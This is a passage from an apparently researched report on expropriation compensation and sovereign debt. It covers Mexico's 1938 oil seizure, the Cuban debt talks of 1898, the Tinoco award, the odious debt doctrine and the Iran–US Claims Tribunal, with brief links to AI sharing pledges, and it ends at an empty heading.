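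The Supreme Court upheld the award at the start of March 1938. Earlier that year the companies had offered $6.5 million if they could keep complete control of staffing, but the union expected them to use that control to lay off many workers. Mexican Petroleum, Jersey Standard's main subsidiary in the country, now closed 23 wells and moved its stored oil to the port of Tampico. On 15 March the companies told the board they could not comply. The board suspended all labour contracts, and workers began to seize loading terminals and shut down pipelines. Cárdenas announced the expropriation on 18 March.

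The companies and the government disagreed about whether the companies could afford the award. The companies reported profits of $3.7 million for 1936 and put the award's annual cost at $10.7 million. The government put the cost at $7.3 million and the profits at $15.4 million, and accused the companies of shifting income abroad. The award would therefore have taken 47 percent of profits by the government's figures, or 288 percent by the companies' figures. Almost all the disagreement about profits concerned Mexican Eagle.

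The American companies had less at stake in Mexico. Salt water had been entering their oilfields since the 1920s, and Mexican Petroleum lost money in most years of the 1930s. They also had better properties abroad, especially in Venezuela, and did not want to encourage unions and governments there. Bolivia had nationalized Jersey Standard's concessions only a year earlier.

Britain suspected a political motive. In a note of 8 April, reprinted in Hansard (1938), the record of Parliament, it called the labour issue a "veil of legality" for a wish to own the oilfields and asked for the properties back. The American evidence is mixed. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, Sumner Welles told the Mexican ambassador that Cárdenas had acted just as the companies were offering to accept nearly all the terms of the award. But the ambassador told Welles that Cárdenas had seemed to waver on the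 telephone on 19 March, which would be odd if he were carrying out a long-standing plan.

The American ambassador, Josephus Daniels, reported in *The Ambassador in Mexico (Daniels) to the Secretary of State* that the decree required the finance minister to pay the companies in cash within ten years, out of a share of the oil from their former properties. Welles told the Mexicans that the promise "carried no conviction whatever", since everyone knew that the government had no money. Cárdenas then gave Daniels a written pledge, printed in the news magazine TIME, that Mexico would honour "its obligations of today and its obligations of yesterday".

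### The Hull formula

The legal argument over compensation began with farmland, which Mexico had been expropriating since 1915 as part of its land reform. American owners claimed $10.1 million for farms taken since August 1927, and none of them had received anything. In a note to the Mexican ambassador on 21 July 1938, Hull protested that Mexico had not paid "adequate, effective and prompt compensation" (State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)*, 1938).

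Under what lawyers now call the Hull formula, payment must match the value of the property, be in money the owner can use, and come without long delay. Hull argued that a government free to pay whenever its finances allowed could take far more than it could ever pay for. In his view, a seizure backed only by an intention to pay one day was still confiscation rather than expropriation.

Eduardo Hay, the Mexican foreign minister, replied in August that international law did not require immediate or deferred compensation for expropriations "of a general and impersonal character". According to TIME's *Mexico Apparent Failure*, he meant reforms that applied to a whole class of property, and he contrasted the uplift of an entire people with the financial interests of a few individuals. He offered to negotiate the value of the land and how to pay for it under Mexican law.

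The two positions differ most when a government is poor. Hull's position meant that a state that could not pay at once could not lawfully carry out a land reform that affected foreigners, while Hay's meant that foreign owners lost their protection just when a government was taking the most.

Neither man gave way on the principle. Hull told the Mexicans they would need "exactly one thousand years" to convince his government, according to a State Department record. But in November 1938 the two governments agreed to let a commission value the farms, and the following May Hay handed Daniels a first cheque for $1 million. The State Department still insisted that the law required prompt payment in full.

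Hull applied the formula to oil in the spring of 1940, in another State Department note to the ambassador. He wrote that two years had passed and the companies had not received one cent. He proposed arbitration, but Hay refused, saying the dispute was domestic. In December 1939, Mexico's Supreme Court had already rejected the companies' challenge to the decree.

### Boycott, silver and a failed revolt

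The companies refused to market Mexican oil, and Britain boycotted it. Mexican Eagle also tried to stop others from buying it, with little success. A US federal court dismissed a claim over $1.7 million worth of oil because of sovereign immunity, and Belgian and Dutch courts ruled similarly. A French court at first sided with Mexican Eagle, but the company lost on appeal and had to compensate distributors who had waited ten months for their oil. Mexico's exports fell by half, and Nazi Germany became its main customer. Growing demand at home helped Pemex, the new state oil company, survive.

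Some oilmen hoped for a change of government, as holders of Russian bonds had twenty years earlier. In May 1938 the legislature of San Luis Potosí, a state controlled by the strongman Saturnino Cedillo, disowned Cárdenas, citing the oil expropriation as one reason. Cedillo's revolt never had a chance of success. Lorenzo Meyer Cosío's *El conflicto petrolero entre México y los Estados Unidos (1938-1941)* reports contacts between Cedillo and the companies but no clear proof that they paid him. Almost every political group in Mexico supported the expropriation, including employers and the Catholic hierarchy.

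The United States could exert more pressure through silver, which had supplied 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. In March 1938 the US Treasury announced that it was ending its agreement to buy Mexican silver. Maurer argues that the companies manoeuvred a reluctant President Roosevelt into supporting them, and that Mexico paid as a result. But the silver sanction is weak evidence for his argument. Treasury opposition forced Hull to back down, according to the State Department, and in August TIME reported that American silver purchases were still keeping the Mexican government afloat. Roosevelt did not want to drive Mexico towards Germany.

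### Three settlements

Harry Sinclair, whose oil company had been expropriated, settled with Mexico separately from the other companies in the spring of 1940. TIME's *MEXICO* (1940) puts the settlement at $9 million in cash over three years, plus 20 to 30 million barrels of cheap oil. *The Empire Struck Back* gives $8 million plus a discount of 25 cents a barrel on 20 million barrels, worth another $5 million. Mexican records show cash payments of about $9.6 million by 1942.

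Sinclair seems to have benefited from settling first. The Mexican government estimated that Jersey Standard's subsidiary had earned about three times as much as Sinclair's in 1936, yet Jersey Standard's later award of $18.4 million was less than twice what Sinclair received in cash. Mexico probably paid Sinclair extra to break the boycott.

The war brought the other American companies to a settlement. In November 1941 the United States offered Mexico $40 million to stabilize its currency and a $30 million credit for roads, and offered to buy 6 million ounces of silver a month, as The Press (1941) of New Zealand reported. Mexico agreed to pay $40 million for property claims that did not involve oil. For the oil claims, each government appointed an expert, Morris Cooke for the United States and Manuel Zevada for Mexico.

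In April 1942 Cooke and Zevada valued the American properties, apart from Sinclair's, at $23,995,991. Some accounts put the settlement at $29 million because they include interest. Mexico paid $9 million in 1942, $3.8 million in 1943 and about $4.1 million in each of the next four years. These payments add up to the $29,137,700.84 that TIME reported when the governments agreed on the schedule. The payment was not prompt by Hull's formula, since the companies received nothing for four years and most of the money between 1943 and 1947.

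Mexican Eagle waited longer for a settlement. *MEXICO FIRM* reported that Cárdenas had denied Britain any right to intervene because the company was a Mexican corporation. Britain also feared that Venezuela and Iran, which had gained from its boycott of Mexican oil, would retaliate if it started buying again. But after the war Mexico wanted $150 million in new American credits, and the United States quietly agreed to a British request to withhold loans until Mexico settled. The wish to borrow again led Mexico to settle even though the lender and the claimant were in different countries. In 1947 it agreed to pay $81.5 million, and interest raised the total to $132.8 million.

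| | Sinclair, 1940 | Other American companies, 1942 | Mexican Eagle, 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed sum | $8 million to $9 million, plus cheap oil | $24.0 million, plus interest | $81.5 million, plus interest |
| Cash that Mexico paid | $9.6 million | $30.2 million | $132.8 million |
| Years of payment | 1940 to 1942 | 1942 to 1953, nearly all by 1947 | 1948 to 1962 |

The workers, whose court-ordered award had started the dispute, gained less than they had expected. The government had taken over the companies for refusing to pay the award, but then found that it could not afford to pay it either. It refused to let the union run the industry and never carried out the award in full. In 1940 Cárdenas asked the workers to let management suspend the award until Pemex could pay the compensation and modernize its equipment. Adjusted for inflation and shorter hours, labour costs per worker rose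 by about a third between 1937 and 1940, but by 1944 they had returned to their 1937 level. The beneficiaries of a company's AI sharing pledge could be similarly disappointed if a state took over the company and could not afford to honour the pledge.

### Who won, and what was the oil worth?

Many people at the time thought Mexico had won. TIME's *Oil Gram of Flesh* declared it the winner "hands down". Independent estimates had put the American properties at well over $100 million, more than four times the award. Meyer Cosío, in a later essay that *The Empire Struck Back* quotes, concluded that Mexico had paid Mexican Eagle only a third of what its property was worth. By not paying in full for the oil deposits, Mexico had destroyed what was left of the Calles-Morrow agreement.

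These estimates differ so widely because oil in the ground has no obvious price. Suppose a field holds 100 million barrels, and its owner can extract 5 million a year for 20 years. Each barrel sells for $1 and costs 80 cents to produce. The oil will sell for $100 million in total, but the profit is $1 million a year, and an investor who wants an 8 percent return would pay about $9.8 million for the field today. If the wells and pipelines cost $10 million to build and have lost 40 percent of their value, a government that pays only for equipment owes $6 million.

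In the spring of 1938 Roosevelt favoured having Mexico pay what the owners had spent, less depreciation. Maurer instead values the companies at what investors were willing to pay for them. This avoids the legal dispute over who owned the subsoil, because investors pay for the profits they expect from the oil, whether the company owns it or only has a right to extract it.

The companies did well compared with what their Mexican holdings had cost or been worth before the expropriation. Jersey Standard had bought most of Mexican Petroleum in 1932 and the rest in 1935, for the equivalent of $19.2 million in 1938 dollars. Maurer values its compensation, discounted back to 1938, at $19.4 million. Mexican Eagle's shares were worth $12.2 million in 1936, before the labour dispute. Its compensation, discounted and adjusted for inflation, was worth $43.6 million, more than three and a half times as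 much.

The figure for Jersey Standard may be too high. The working version of *The Empire Struck Back* values the payments to all the American companies except Sinclair at $25.3 million in 1938, supposedly after inflation. But discounting the payments at Maurer's rate of 3.2 percent gives about $24.8 million before any adjustment for inflation. US prices rose by more than half between 1938 and 1947. Adjusting for that rise, as Maurer does for Mexican Eagle, reduces Jersey Standard's compensation to about $15 million, nearly four-fifths of what it had paid. That is still far better than the older view implies. The company's fields were also losing money and running down, so the oil left in them was probably not worth much.

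Mexican Eagle is harder to judge. It owned the rights to Poza Rica, the one large new discovery, so it held most of the valuable oil. Its share price may also have already reflected the danger of expropriation. Between 1933 and 1936 its return on assets rose from 5 to 8 percent, but its shares lost more than 60 percent of their value after inflation, while Jersey Standard's rose by about a third. If Mexican Eagle's shares had kept pace with Jersey Standard's, the company would have been worth about $45 million in 1936, slightly more than its compensation. This calculation is rough, and it starts from a year when the news from Poza Rica had pushed the shares up. But investors who fear that a government will take a company without paying will pay little for its shares, and a government that then pays the market price benefits from the fear it created. The same would be true of an AI company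 whose investors expected a state takeover.

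## Cuba in 1898, Costa Rica in 1923 and the odious debt doctrine

Soviet Russia denied owing the Tsar's debts, and Mexico argued mainly about how much it owed. A new government can also accept that states normally inherit debts but argue, under the doctrine of odious debt, that a particular debt never bound the state. Supporters of the doctrine usually cite the American refusal to take over Cuba's debts in 1898 and a 1923 arbitration over money that a Costa Rican ruler took with him into exile. Both precedents support a narrower rule than the one many campaigners for debt relief want.

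### The Paris peace talks of 1898

Spain lost a war with the United States in 1898, after the Americans intervened in a Cuban rebellion against Spanish rule. Ludington, Gulati and Brophy (2010), in *Applied Legal History*, put Cuba's debt at $325 million in 1896 and cite estimates of $406 million to $520 million for the end of the war. Much of the debt came from Spain's war against Cuban insurgents between 1868 and 1878, and from Spanish expeditions to Mexico and Santo Domingo. From 1876 Spain sold bonds in Europe, supposedly to consolidate the debt. It pledged Cuban customs duties and other taxes as security, and added its own guarantee. Apparently none of the proceeds paid off the old debt or helped Cuba's economy.

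Five American and five Spanish commissioners attended the first session in Paris on 1 October 1898, according to the protocols that the New York Journal and Advertiser published. The Americans did not invite any Cubans. The two sides spent the first two weeks on the debt.

Spain proposed to transfer sovereignty over Cuba to the United States, together with the obligations it had lawfully contracted there. It limited these to debts that had served Cuba or were chargeable to the island's own treasury. The Americans wanted Spain to "relinquish" Cuba instead. The United States would then never become sovereign there and would inherit no debts.

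The Americans argued mainly on accounting grounds that the debts issued in Cuba's name were really Spain's. Cuba had no legal power to borrow, because Spain controlled its finances. Before 1861 the island had raised far more revenue than its government spent, and it began to run deficits only when Spain charged it for wars elsewhere and for fighting the insurgents. Spain had also issued and guaranteed the bonds itself. Ludington and colleagues compare this argument to "piercing the veil" of a company, where a court holds a parent company liable for a subsidiary's debts because the parent has abused the legal separation between them.

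After making this argument, the Americans added a moral one. They said that if only a minority of Cubans had supported the rebellions, it would be unfair to charge the whole island for suppressing them. If most Cubans had supported the rebellions, it would be even more unfair to make Cubans pay for a war against their own independence. The Americans also said the bondholders had known the risk they were taking.

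Spain then offered to let arbitrators divide the debt, with the United States responsible only for money spent on improvements in Cuba. The American commissioners were tempted, and asked Washington whether they could encourage the Cubans to accept debts for peaceful public works. President William McKinley refused to take on any Cuban debt or to encourage Cuba to do so.

Under the *Treaty of Peace*, signed on 10 December 1898, Spain gave up Cuba, kept the debt and received $20 million for the Philippines. In 1909 Spain asked the independent Cuban government to pay a share of the debt, but Cuba refused, citing the treaty. The bondholders, most of them French and British, still had their claim against Spain as guarantor.

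Megliani (2024), in *The Odious Debt Doctrine*, regards the $20 million as disguised compensation for the debt. If so, the payment covered less than 5 percent of it, even by the lowest estimate for the end of the war. McKinley's refusal to accept even the debts that had benefited Cubans is a bigger problem for anyone who cites Cuba as a precedent, because the United States was not following the principle its commissioners had argued for.

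### The Tinoco award

Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's minister of defence, overthrew the president in January 1917 and then won an election. President Woodrow Wilson refused to recognize his government because it had come to power unconstitutionally, and Britain also refused under American pressure. Tinoco resigned in August 1919 after an armed revolt and went abroad.

The Royal Bank of Canada had paid about $200,000 from the government's account for Tinoco and his brother. The brother's half was supposedly four years' salary and expenses for opening a diplomatic mission in Italy. The bank had received 998,000 colones in large notes in exchange for a government cheque, according to the arbitration agreement in the British foreign ministry's treaty archive, FCDO (1923). Costa Rica's next government annulled Tinoco's transactions and refused to honour the notes. It also cancelled an oil concession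 that a British-owned company had obtained in June 1918.

Britain took up both claims. The two governments chose William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States and a former president, as sole arbitrator.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had never been a government, in law or in fact, and so could not bind the country. Taft held that the regime was a government because Tinoco had actually controlled Costa Rica, even though he had seized power unconstitutionally and the United States and Britain had refused to recognize him. Under the continuity rule, the next government was therefore responsible for the regime's obligations.

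Taft nevertheless rejected the bank's claim. The bank had to prove that it had supplied the money for the government's legitimate use, and Taft found the transactions "full of irregularities". The bank knew that Tinoco wanted the money to live on in exile and that his brother could hardly expect to represent Costa Rica in Italy once the regime had fallen. Costa Rica did not have to repay what the bank had knowingly given to two men for their private use.

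The oil company also lost, but because Tinoco's government had not obtained the legislative approval that Costa Rican law required for such a concession. The contract was therefore invalid whoever was in power.

Costa Rica had acquired a $100,000 mortgage on the brother's estate to recover his share of the money. Taft ruled that Costa Rica could not disown the payment and also keep the mortgage, so the bank should have it. He decided this point on grounds of fairness, according to the digest in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988). With the mortgage, the bank could hope to recover about half of its claim.

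Taft was an unlikely ally for opponents of sovereign debt, because as president he had encouraged American banks to lend in Central America, believing that loans would spread American influence more cheaply than troops. Ludington and colleagues argue that he would not have wanted lenders to have to investigate how democratic a government was. A bank can avoid lending to a ruler it knows is about to steal the money much more easily than it can carry out such an investigation.

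### Sack's three conditions

The phrase "odious debt" became attached to these cases through the émigré jurist Alexander Sack, who published a treatise in French in 1927 on how changes in a state affect its debts. Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson (2007), in *The Dilemma of Odious Debts*, summarize his conditions as follows:

- a despotic power contracted the debt;
- the purpose was not in the general interests or needs of the state;
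- the lender knew that the proceeds would not benefit the nation as a whole.

A debt that meets all three conditions is the regime's personal debt, and the lender can collect it only from the regime. The state must therefore still repay money that a dictator borrowed to build a useful railway, or that an elected government borrowed to build a useless one. Sack wanted an international tribunal to decide each case, with the burden of proof on the new government. He accepted that a loan might be only partly odious, and that the state would then still owe the part that had benefited its people.

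Most of this was not new. Lawyers already made an exception for war debts, which a defeated government had taken on to fight the side that replaced it. After annexing the Boer republics of South Africa, for example, Britain refused to take over the debts they had incurred since their war with it began. It later paid some holders of Boer war notes up to two shillings in the pound, or 10 percent.

Sack also intended the exception to be narrow. Ludington and Gulati think he meant it to apply only when territory changed hands, and not after a revolution within the same state. If so, it would not cover most of the debts for which campaigners now invoke it. Sack cited the Cuban negotiations in support of the doctrine. He discussed the Tinoco award elsewhere in the book but did not cite it as support.

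Scholars also disagree about Sack's first condition. Some say it requires a despotic regime and others a lack of popular consent, and the two tests can give different results. An elected president who borrows in secret, without the parliamentary vote that the constitution requires, is not a despot, but the people have arguably not consented. Conversely, a dictator might hold a fair referendum on a loan and win it. Buchheit and colleagues suggest that Sack assumed nobody consents to a despot's borrowing.

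Pénet (2018), in *Rethinking Odious Debt*, describes another reading, in which Sack cared mainly about misuse of the money and the lender's complicity, and much less about the type of government. Sack's proposed tribunal offers some support for this. According to Buchheit and colleagues, the new government would have to prove that the debt had a harmful purpose and that the lender knew this, but not that the old government was despotic. Ludington and Gulati, however, say it would have to prove despotism as well. Pénet attributes the more flexible reading partly to Ludington and her co-authors, although they treat despotism as Sack's first condition and then argue that the precedents do not support that condition.

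Few reviewers at the time paid much attention to the doctrine. Thomas Baty, an international lawyer, objected that it required judging whether a government was good or bad, which international law had always refused to do. He also pointed out that a lender could protect itself by stipulating that part of a despot's loan was for school equipment. Ernst Feilchenfeld, who published a treatise on public debts in 1931, wrote that the American and British arguments about odious debts had not become law.

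### Do the precedents require a despot?

Ludington and colleagues tested Sack's conditions against American practice. They found support for the conditions about misuse and the lender's knowledge, but little or none for the requirement that the regime be despotic. They wrote that "bad regimes can incur good debts".

The Tinoco award supports them, since Taft expressly refused to consider the regime's legitimacy. It would also have been hard to decide whether Tinoco was a despot. He had won an election and was popular at first. His successor, Julio Acosta, won a nearly uncontested election, and the United States initially withheld recognition from him too.

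The evidence from Cuba is more mixed. The Americans did not deny that Spain was Cuba's lawful ruler or that it had the right to borrow. But they complained, in a passage that Sack quoted, that Spain had imposed the debts on Cubans "without their consent and by force of arms". The negotiations therefore offer some support for making lack of consent a condition of the doctrine, but none for making despotism one.

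Ludington and colleagues also looked at three waves of repudiation within the United States. After a financial panic in 1837, Mississippi repudiated $7 million of debt, Florida $4 million, Michigan about $2.3 million and Arkansas $500,000. Foreigners held much of this debt. Defenders of repudiation argued that taxpayers had gained little from the loans and that lenders had been reckless. Nobody seems to have argued that the borrowing governments were illegitimate. Courts largely let the repudiations stand, either because officials had borrowed without proper authority or because the US Constitution protected states from suits over these debts in federal court.

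Investors long remembered Mississippi's default. When the Confederacy, the breakaway government of the southern slave states, tried to sell bonds in London in 1863, a United States agent reminded buyers of it.

The Confederacy lost the Civil War in 1865, and the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution then made it illegal to pay any debt "incurred in aid of insurrection or rebellion". The Supreme Court treated some acts of the rebel states as valid, but in *Texas v. White* (1869) it let Texas recover US government bonds that a state military board had sold to help the war effort. The buyers had been on notice because the bonds were selling below their normal value.

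In *Keith v. Clark* (1878), by contrast, the court upheld notes that the Bank of Tennessee had issued during the war, because nothing showed that they had financed the rebellion. The official who refused to accept them for taxes had to prove that they had, whereas Taft made the Royal Bank prove that its payments were legitimate. Who bears the burden of proof matters a great deal, because few people can establish decades later what a government did with borrowed money.

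The third wave came after Reconstruction, the period from 1865 to 1877 when federal troops occupied the South and Black men voted and held office there. White Democrats who regained control of the southern legislatures refused to pay many of the debts from that period. Louisiana repudiated $14.4 million and scaled down another $8.6 million. North Carolina repudiated $12.7 million and South Carolina $11.6 million.

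These legislatures argued much as Sack later did. They called the Reconstruction governments illegitimate and corrupt, and said the people should not have to pay for what usurpers had stolen. Many white historians still accepted this account in the mid-twentieth century. It rested largely on the racist belief that governments in which Black people took part could not be legitimate. Ludington and colleagues use the episode to show how easily a test of legitimacy can serve whoever has just taken power.

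The American cases are better evidence of how politicians behave than of international law, because courts decided them under the US Constitution and the repudiating states were not independent countries. Another legal historian, Michael Hoeflich, doubts there is any doctrine behind such repudiations and thinks states were simply acting in their own interest. The Tinoco award is the only one of these cases in which an international arbitrator refused a lender repayment because of what the lender knew about the use of the money.

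### Where the law stands

Odious debt is not an established exception to the continuity rule. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the UN special rapporteur for the 1983 convention on state debts, proposed including odious debts, but the final text left them out. Megliani thinks the convention's references to equitable division could let negotiators apply the idea without naming it. This would help only when states break up or territory changes hands, and the convention is not in force.

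According to Megliani, most scholars do not think the doctrine has become customary law either. Buchheit and colleagues quote the law professor Anna Gelpern, who wrote in 2005 that no tribunal had ever cited it to invalidate a sovereign debt. Governments have tried to use it, however. In the 1980s American bondholders sued China over bonds that its imperial government had issued in 1911. According to Backer's *Odious Debt Wears Two Faces* (2007), China replied that the bonds were odious because they had helped Western powers dominate the country. The court dismissed the case because the law that would have let it hear suits against foreign states did not apply retroactively.

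The doctrine can still matter in negotiations. Pénet argues that it is most useful as a political claim, and that it helped win relief on Iraq's debts after 2003. He would extend it to reckless lending to democracies, such as the loans Greece took before and after its debt crisis began in late 2009.

### Three ways to make it work

The economists Michael Kremer and Seema Jayachandran proposed that an international body declare in advance which regimes are odious. After the declaration, a regime could no longer bind its successors to repay new loans, and anyone who lent to it would do so at their own risk.

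Suppose a bank wants an expected return of 5 percent on a one-year loan of 100 to a government with a 20 percent chance of falling within the year. If any successor would repay the loan, the bank can charge 5 percent. If a successor would repay nothing, the bank must charge about 31 percent, because an 80 percent chance of receiving 131.25 has an expected value of 105. The regime may not borrow at all at that rate. Existing loans would be unaffected, and governments not labelled odious could borrow as before.

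Deciding which debts are odious after the loans are made, under a vague rule, could make ordinary loans more expensive. By the same arithmetic, if banks saw a 5 percent chance that a future government would repudiate an ordinary loan, they would have to charge every such borrower about 10.5 percent interest instead of 5 percent.

The main objection to advance labelling is that nobody can be trusted to apply the labels. Buchheit and colleagues point out that the United States and its allies favoured Saddam Hussein in the early 1980s as a barrier against Iran, and condemned him only later. Ferdinand Marcos twice won election as president of the Philippines before he declared martial law, so it is unclear when his debts would have become odious. The United States also came close to labelling Tinoco's regime in 1917, when it announced that it would not support claims by Americans who did business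 with him, but Taft still treated the regime as a government.

Buchheit and colleagues would rely on ordinary contract law rather than judge regimes. New York law governs many loans to governments, and courts there will not enforce a contract obtained by bribery. If a bank lets officials steal part of a loan in return for the business, a later government could use this as a defence against repayment, even if the officials belonged to an elected government. Selling the loan would not remove the defence, since a buyer would normally acquire no better rights than the bank had.

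In 2006 an arbitral tribunal applied similar reasoning when it dismissed a businessman's claim against Kenya because he had obtained his contract by paying President Daniel arap Moi $2 million. In 2019 and 2020 Mozambique's Constitutional Council declared state loans and guarantees invalid because the government had bypassed parliament.

A defence based on bribery is hard to prove. Buchheit and colleagues note that modern dictators seldom steal a whole loan, as the Tinocos did. They might instead take a 5 percent commission on a $50 million loan for a children's hospital, small enough that the lender can claim not to have noticed. The defence also does not help if a dictator borrows openly for a cruel purpose, such as building political prisons, without taking a bribe.

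Megliani's proposal, from 2024, concerns how much the state should repay. He argues that Britain and the United States, whose courts hear most of these disputes, will never adopt a rule under which lenders lose everything. National laws should therefore recognize odious debt but make the state repay whatever part of the loan benefited its population. His model is a British law of 2010 that limits how much creditors can recover from some very poor countries. Spending on schools or clinics would normally count as a benefit, and spending on repression would not. Ordinary government purchases under a dictatorship would count only at their current market value. For a loan of 100, the result might look like this:

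| What the dictatorship bought | Cost | Amount to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Schools and clinics | 40 | 40 |
| Prisons for political opponents | 30 | 0 |
| Government offices, now worth 12 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

Real loans are rarely so easy to divide because, as Megliani acknowledges, once the money enters the general budget it is hard to tell what it paid for. A loan for clinics may free tax revenue for prisons. Lenders would also bear the risk that a new government could look back on its predecessor's failed projects, dismiss them as worthless and refuse to pay for them. Ludington and colleagues think that, for much the same reason, Taft gave little weight to whether Costa Ricans had actually benefited.

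### When the beneficiary lent nothing

A government that refuses to repay a loan keeps the lender's money. If it cancels an AI sharing pledge to people who gave nothing in return, they lose only what they hoped to receive, unless they have already made plans or spent money because of it. Withdrawing a gift is also less likely than repudiating a debt to make lenders raise interest rates, so one of the main practical reasons for the continuity rule largely disappears.

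A new government might not need the odious debt doctrine if it can show that a promise made for nothing in return never created a debt. Taft discussed such a case in his award. In 1849 an American named Jarvis supplied weapons for José Antonio Páez's failed attempt to seize power in Venezuela. Páez came to power thirteen years later and repaid Jarvis with government bonds. After Páez fell, Venezuela refused to pay, and a claims commissioner agreed that it owed nothing because the state had received no lawful benefit in exchange for the bonds. The beneficiaries of a pledge, unlike Jarvis, would not have helped to attack the state, but they would have the same trouble showing what it had received.

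If a pledge does create a legal obligation, Sack's version of the doctrine protects it better than the revised versions do. A pledge to send wealth abroad may bring no direct benefit to the people who pay for it, and the recipients would know that. It could therefore fail the tests of benefit and knowledge even if no one had done anything wrong. Megliani's rule, designed for loans, would reduce the payment to nothing if a court applied it literally to a gift. Under Sack's rule, a pledge by an elected government would still stand, because no despot had made it. Ludington and colleagues want to drop the despotism condition, but it is the one that would matter most to the beneficiaries.

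A mutual pledge would be easier to defend. In Forethought's hypothetical deal between the United States and China, each population receives insurance against losing the race. A new government in the winning country might complain that its people had never needed the insurance, but it could not say that they had received nothing for their promise. Taft's ruling on the oil concession also suggests that a pledge approved by a legislature under the required procedure would be harder to disown than one a president had merely announced.

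## Iran after 1979: frozen assets and a claims tribunal

Iran's revolution of February 1979 overthrew the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had bought huge quantities of American weapons and welcomed American banks, builders and oil companies. That summer the new government nationalized banks, insurance companies and much of heavy industry. Revolutionary committees and state-appointed managers took over many other businesses, and a law of January 1980 allowed the government to annul oil agreements. In November 1979 Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, the acting foreign minister, announced that Iran would not repay the Shah's foreign loans. But Iran's new rulers, like the Soviets, claimed the old regime's assets, including weapons that the Shah had paid for and the United States had not delivered.

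Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, after Bani-Sadr had threatened to withdraw Iran's deposits from American banks, President Jimmy Carter froze them. His order covered all property of Iran's government, central bank and state-controlled bodies that was under US jurisdiction or held by anyone who was (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1990). The frozen assets are usually estimated at about $12 billion.

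American creditors quickly tried to claim the money. Banks set Iran's deposits against its loans, and other companies sued and won court orders attaching Iranian property. But according to *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), the Treasury had ruled that any lien on the frozen assets was void without the government's permission. The rule left the president free to offer to return the money to Iran.

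### The Algiers Accords

In November 1980 Iran's parliament set four conditions for releasing the hostages: a promise not to interfere in Iran, the return of the frozen assets, an end to American claims, and the return of the Shah's wealth. Algeria carried messages between the two governments, which led to the Government of Algeria's *General Declaration* (1981), issued on 19 January with a separate declaration on claims. Iran and the United States each adhered to both declarations, known as the Algiers Accords, without signing a treaty with each other.

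The next day the United States moved about $8 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the overseas branches of American banks to an escrow account at the Bank of England. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986), and Algeria released the money once the 52 hostages had left Iran. Most of it went to repay American and other banks or into a reserve for disputed bank claims, and Iran received $2.87 billion.

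Deposits in the banks' American branches took longer to free because claimants had attached them. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), the United States transferred $2.038 billion in August 1981 to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into a security account and sent the rest to Iran.

| Use of the money released in 1981 | Billions of dollars |
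|---|---|
| Repayment of loans from groups of banks | 3.667 |
| Reserve for disputed bank claims | 1.418 |
| Security account for awards to Americans | 1.000 |
| Paid to Iran | 3.908 |
| Total | 9.993 |

The security account existed only to pay American claims. A claimant who won an award was paid from the account and did not have to find Iranian property and persuade a court to seize it. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. For example, if a $60 million award reduced the balance from $520 million to $460 million, Iran had to deposit $40 million. This duty would last until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award, and Iran would then get back whatever was left.

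In exchange, American companies lost the right to sue Iran in American courts. The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) gave the parties to each claim six months to settle it before it could go to a new tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that had sued Iran's atomic energy agency for about $3.4 million, argued that the president had no power to suspend its suit and cancel its attachment. The US Supreme Court upheld both measures in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* in July 1981. The court let a president settle private claims against a foreign government without the Senate's consent, as it had in its rulings on the Litvinov assignment.

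The United States did not fully keep its promise to end the suits. In 2014 the tribunal ordered it to pay Iran $842,468 for legal costs in American cases that the United States should have ended, according to the American Society of International Law.

### How the tribunal judged a revolution

Iran and the United States each appoint three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses. Americans filed about 4,700 private claims before the deadline of 19 January 1982 and won more than $2.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*. This total does not show what share of their losses they recovered, so it is hard to compare with the percentages that Russia's creditors received.

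Better figures exist for the claims under $250,000, which the two governments settled for a lump sum in 1990. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* lists 3,066 of these claims, of which 1,066 succeeded. The successful claimants received all of their principal, $41.6 million in total, but only 35 percent of their interest. Their awards, including interest, came to more than $86 million, according to the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014), while the fund held $57.8 million, so as a group they received about two-thirds of what the commission had awarded them.

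Claimants who had lost property in the revolution had to show that the government had taken it, because the accords excluded damage by popular movements that were not acts of the state. In *Starrett Housing v. Iran* (1983), an American developer had abandoned a half-built apartment project in Tehran after its staff fled. The tribunal held that foreign investors accept the risk of strikes, unrest and revolution, so the disorder alone did not amount to expropriation. But it found that Iran had expropriated the project in January 1980 by appointing a temporary manager, even though Iran never formally nationalized the project.

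When Americans claimed they had been expelled from Iran, the date they left could matter as much as the act that drove them out. In *Yeager v. Iran* (1987), the tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced an American worker out of his home two days after the revolution succeeded. In *Short v. Iran* (1987), it rejected the claim of an American who had left three days before the revolution succeeded, because he could not link his departure to anything the revolutionaries had done to him.

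On the amount of compensation, the tribunal came closer to Cordell Hull's position in the Mexican dispute than to Eduardo Hay's. The Shah's government had signed a 1955 treaty with the United States that required just compensation, meaning the full equivalent of the property. In *INA Corporation v. Iran* (1985), the tribunal applied this treaty to an insurance company that the revolutionary government had nationalized. Gunnar Lagergren, the Swedish judge who presided, agreed with the result but doubted that general international law still required full compensation when a state nationalized an entire industry, so the treaty probably helped American claimants.

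Even with full compensation, owners bore much of the loss caused by the revolution. In *American International Group v. Iran* (1983), which also concerned an insurer, the tribunal ignored any fall in value that the nationalization itself had caused but took account of earlier changes in Iran's politics and economy. Suppose a company was worth 100 under the Shah, 40 after the revolution had driven away its customers, and 10 once investors expected the state to seize it. Under this approach the state would owe 40. The owner would bear the fall from 100 to 40, but the state could not pay less because fear of seizure had lowered the company's value further, as Mexico may have done with Mexican Eagle.

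### Why Iran paid

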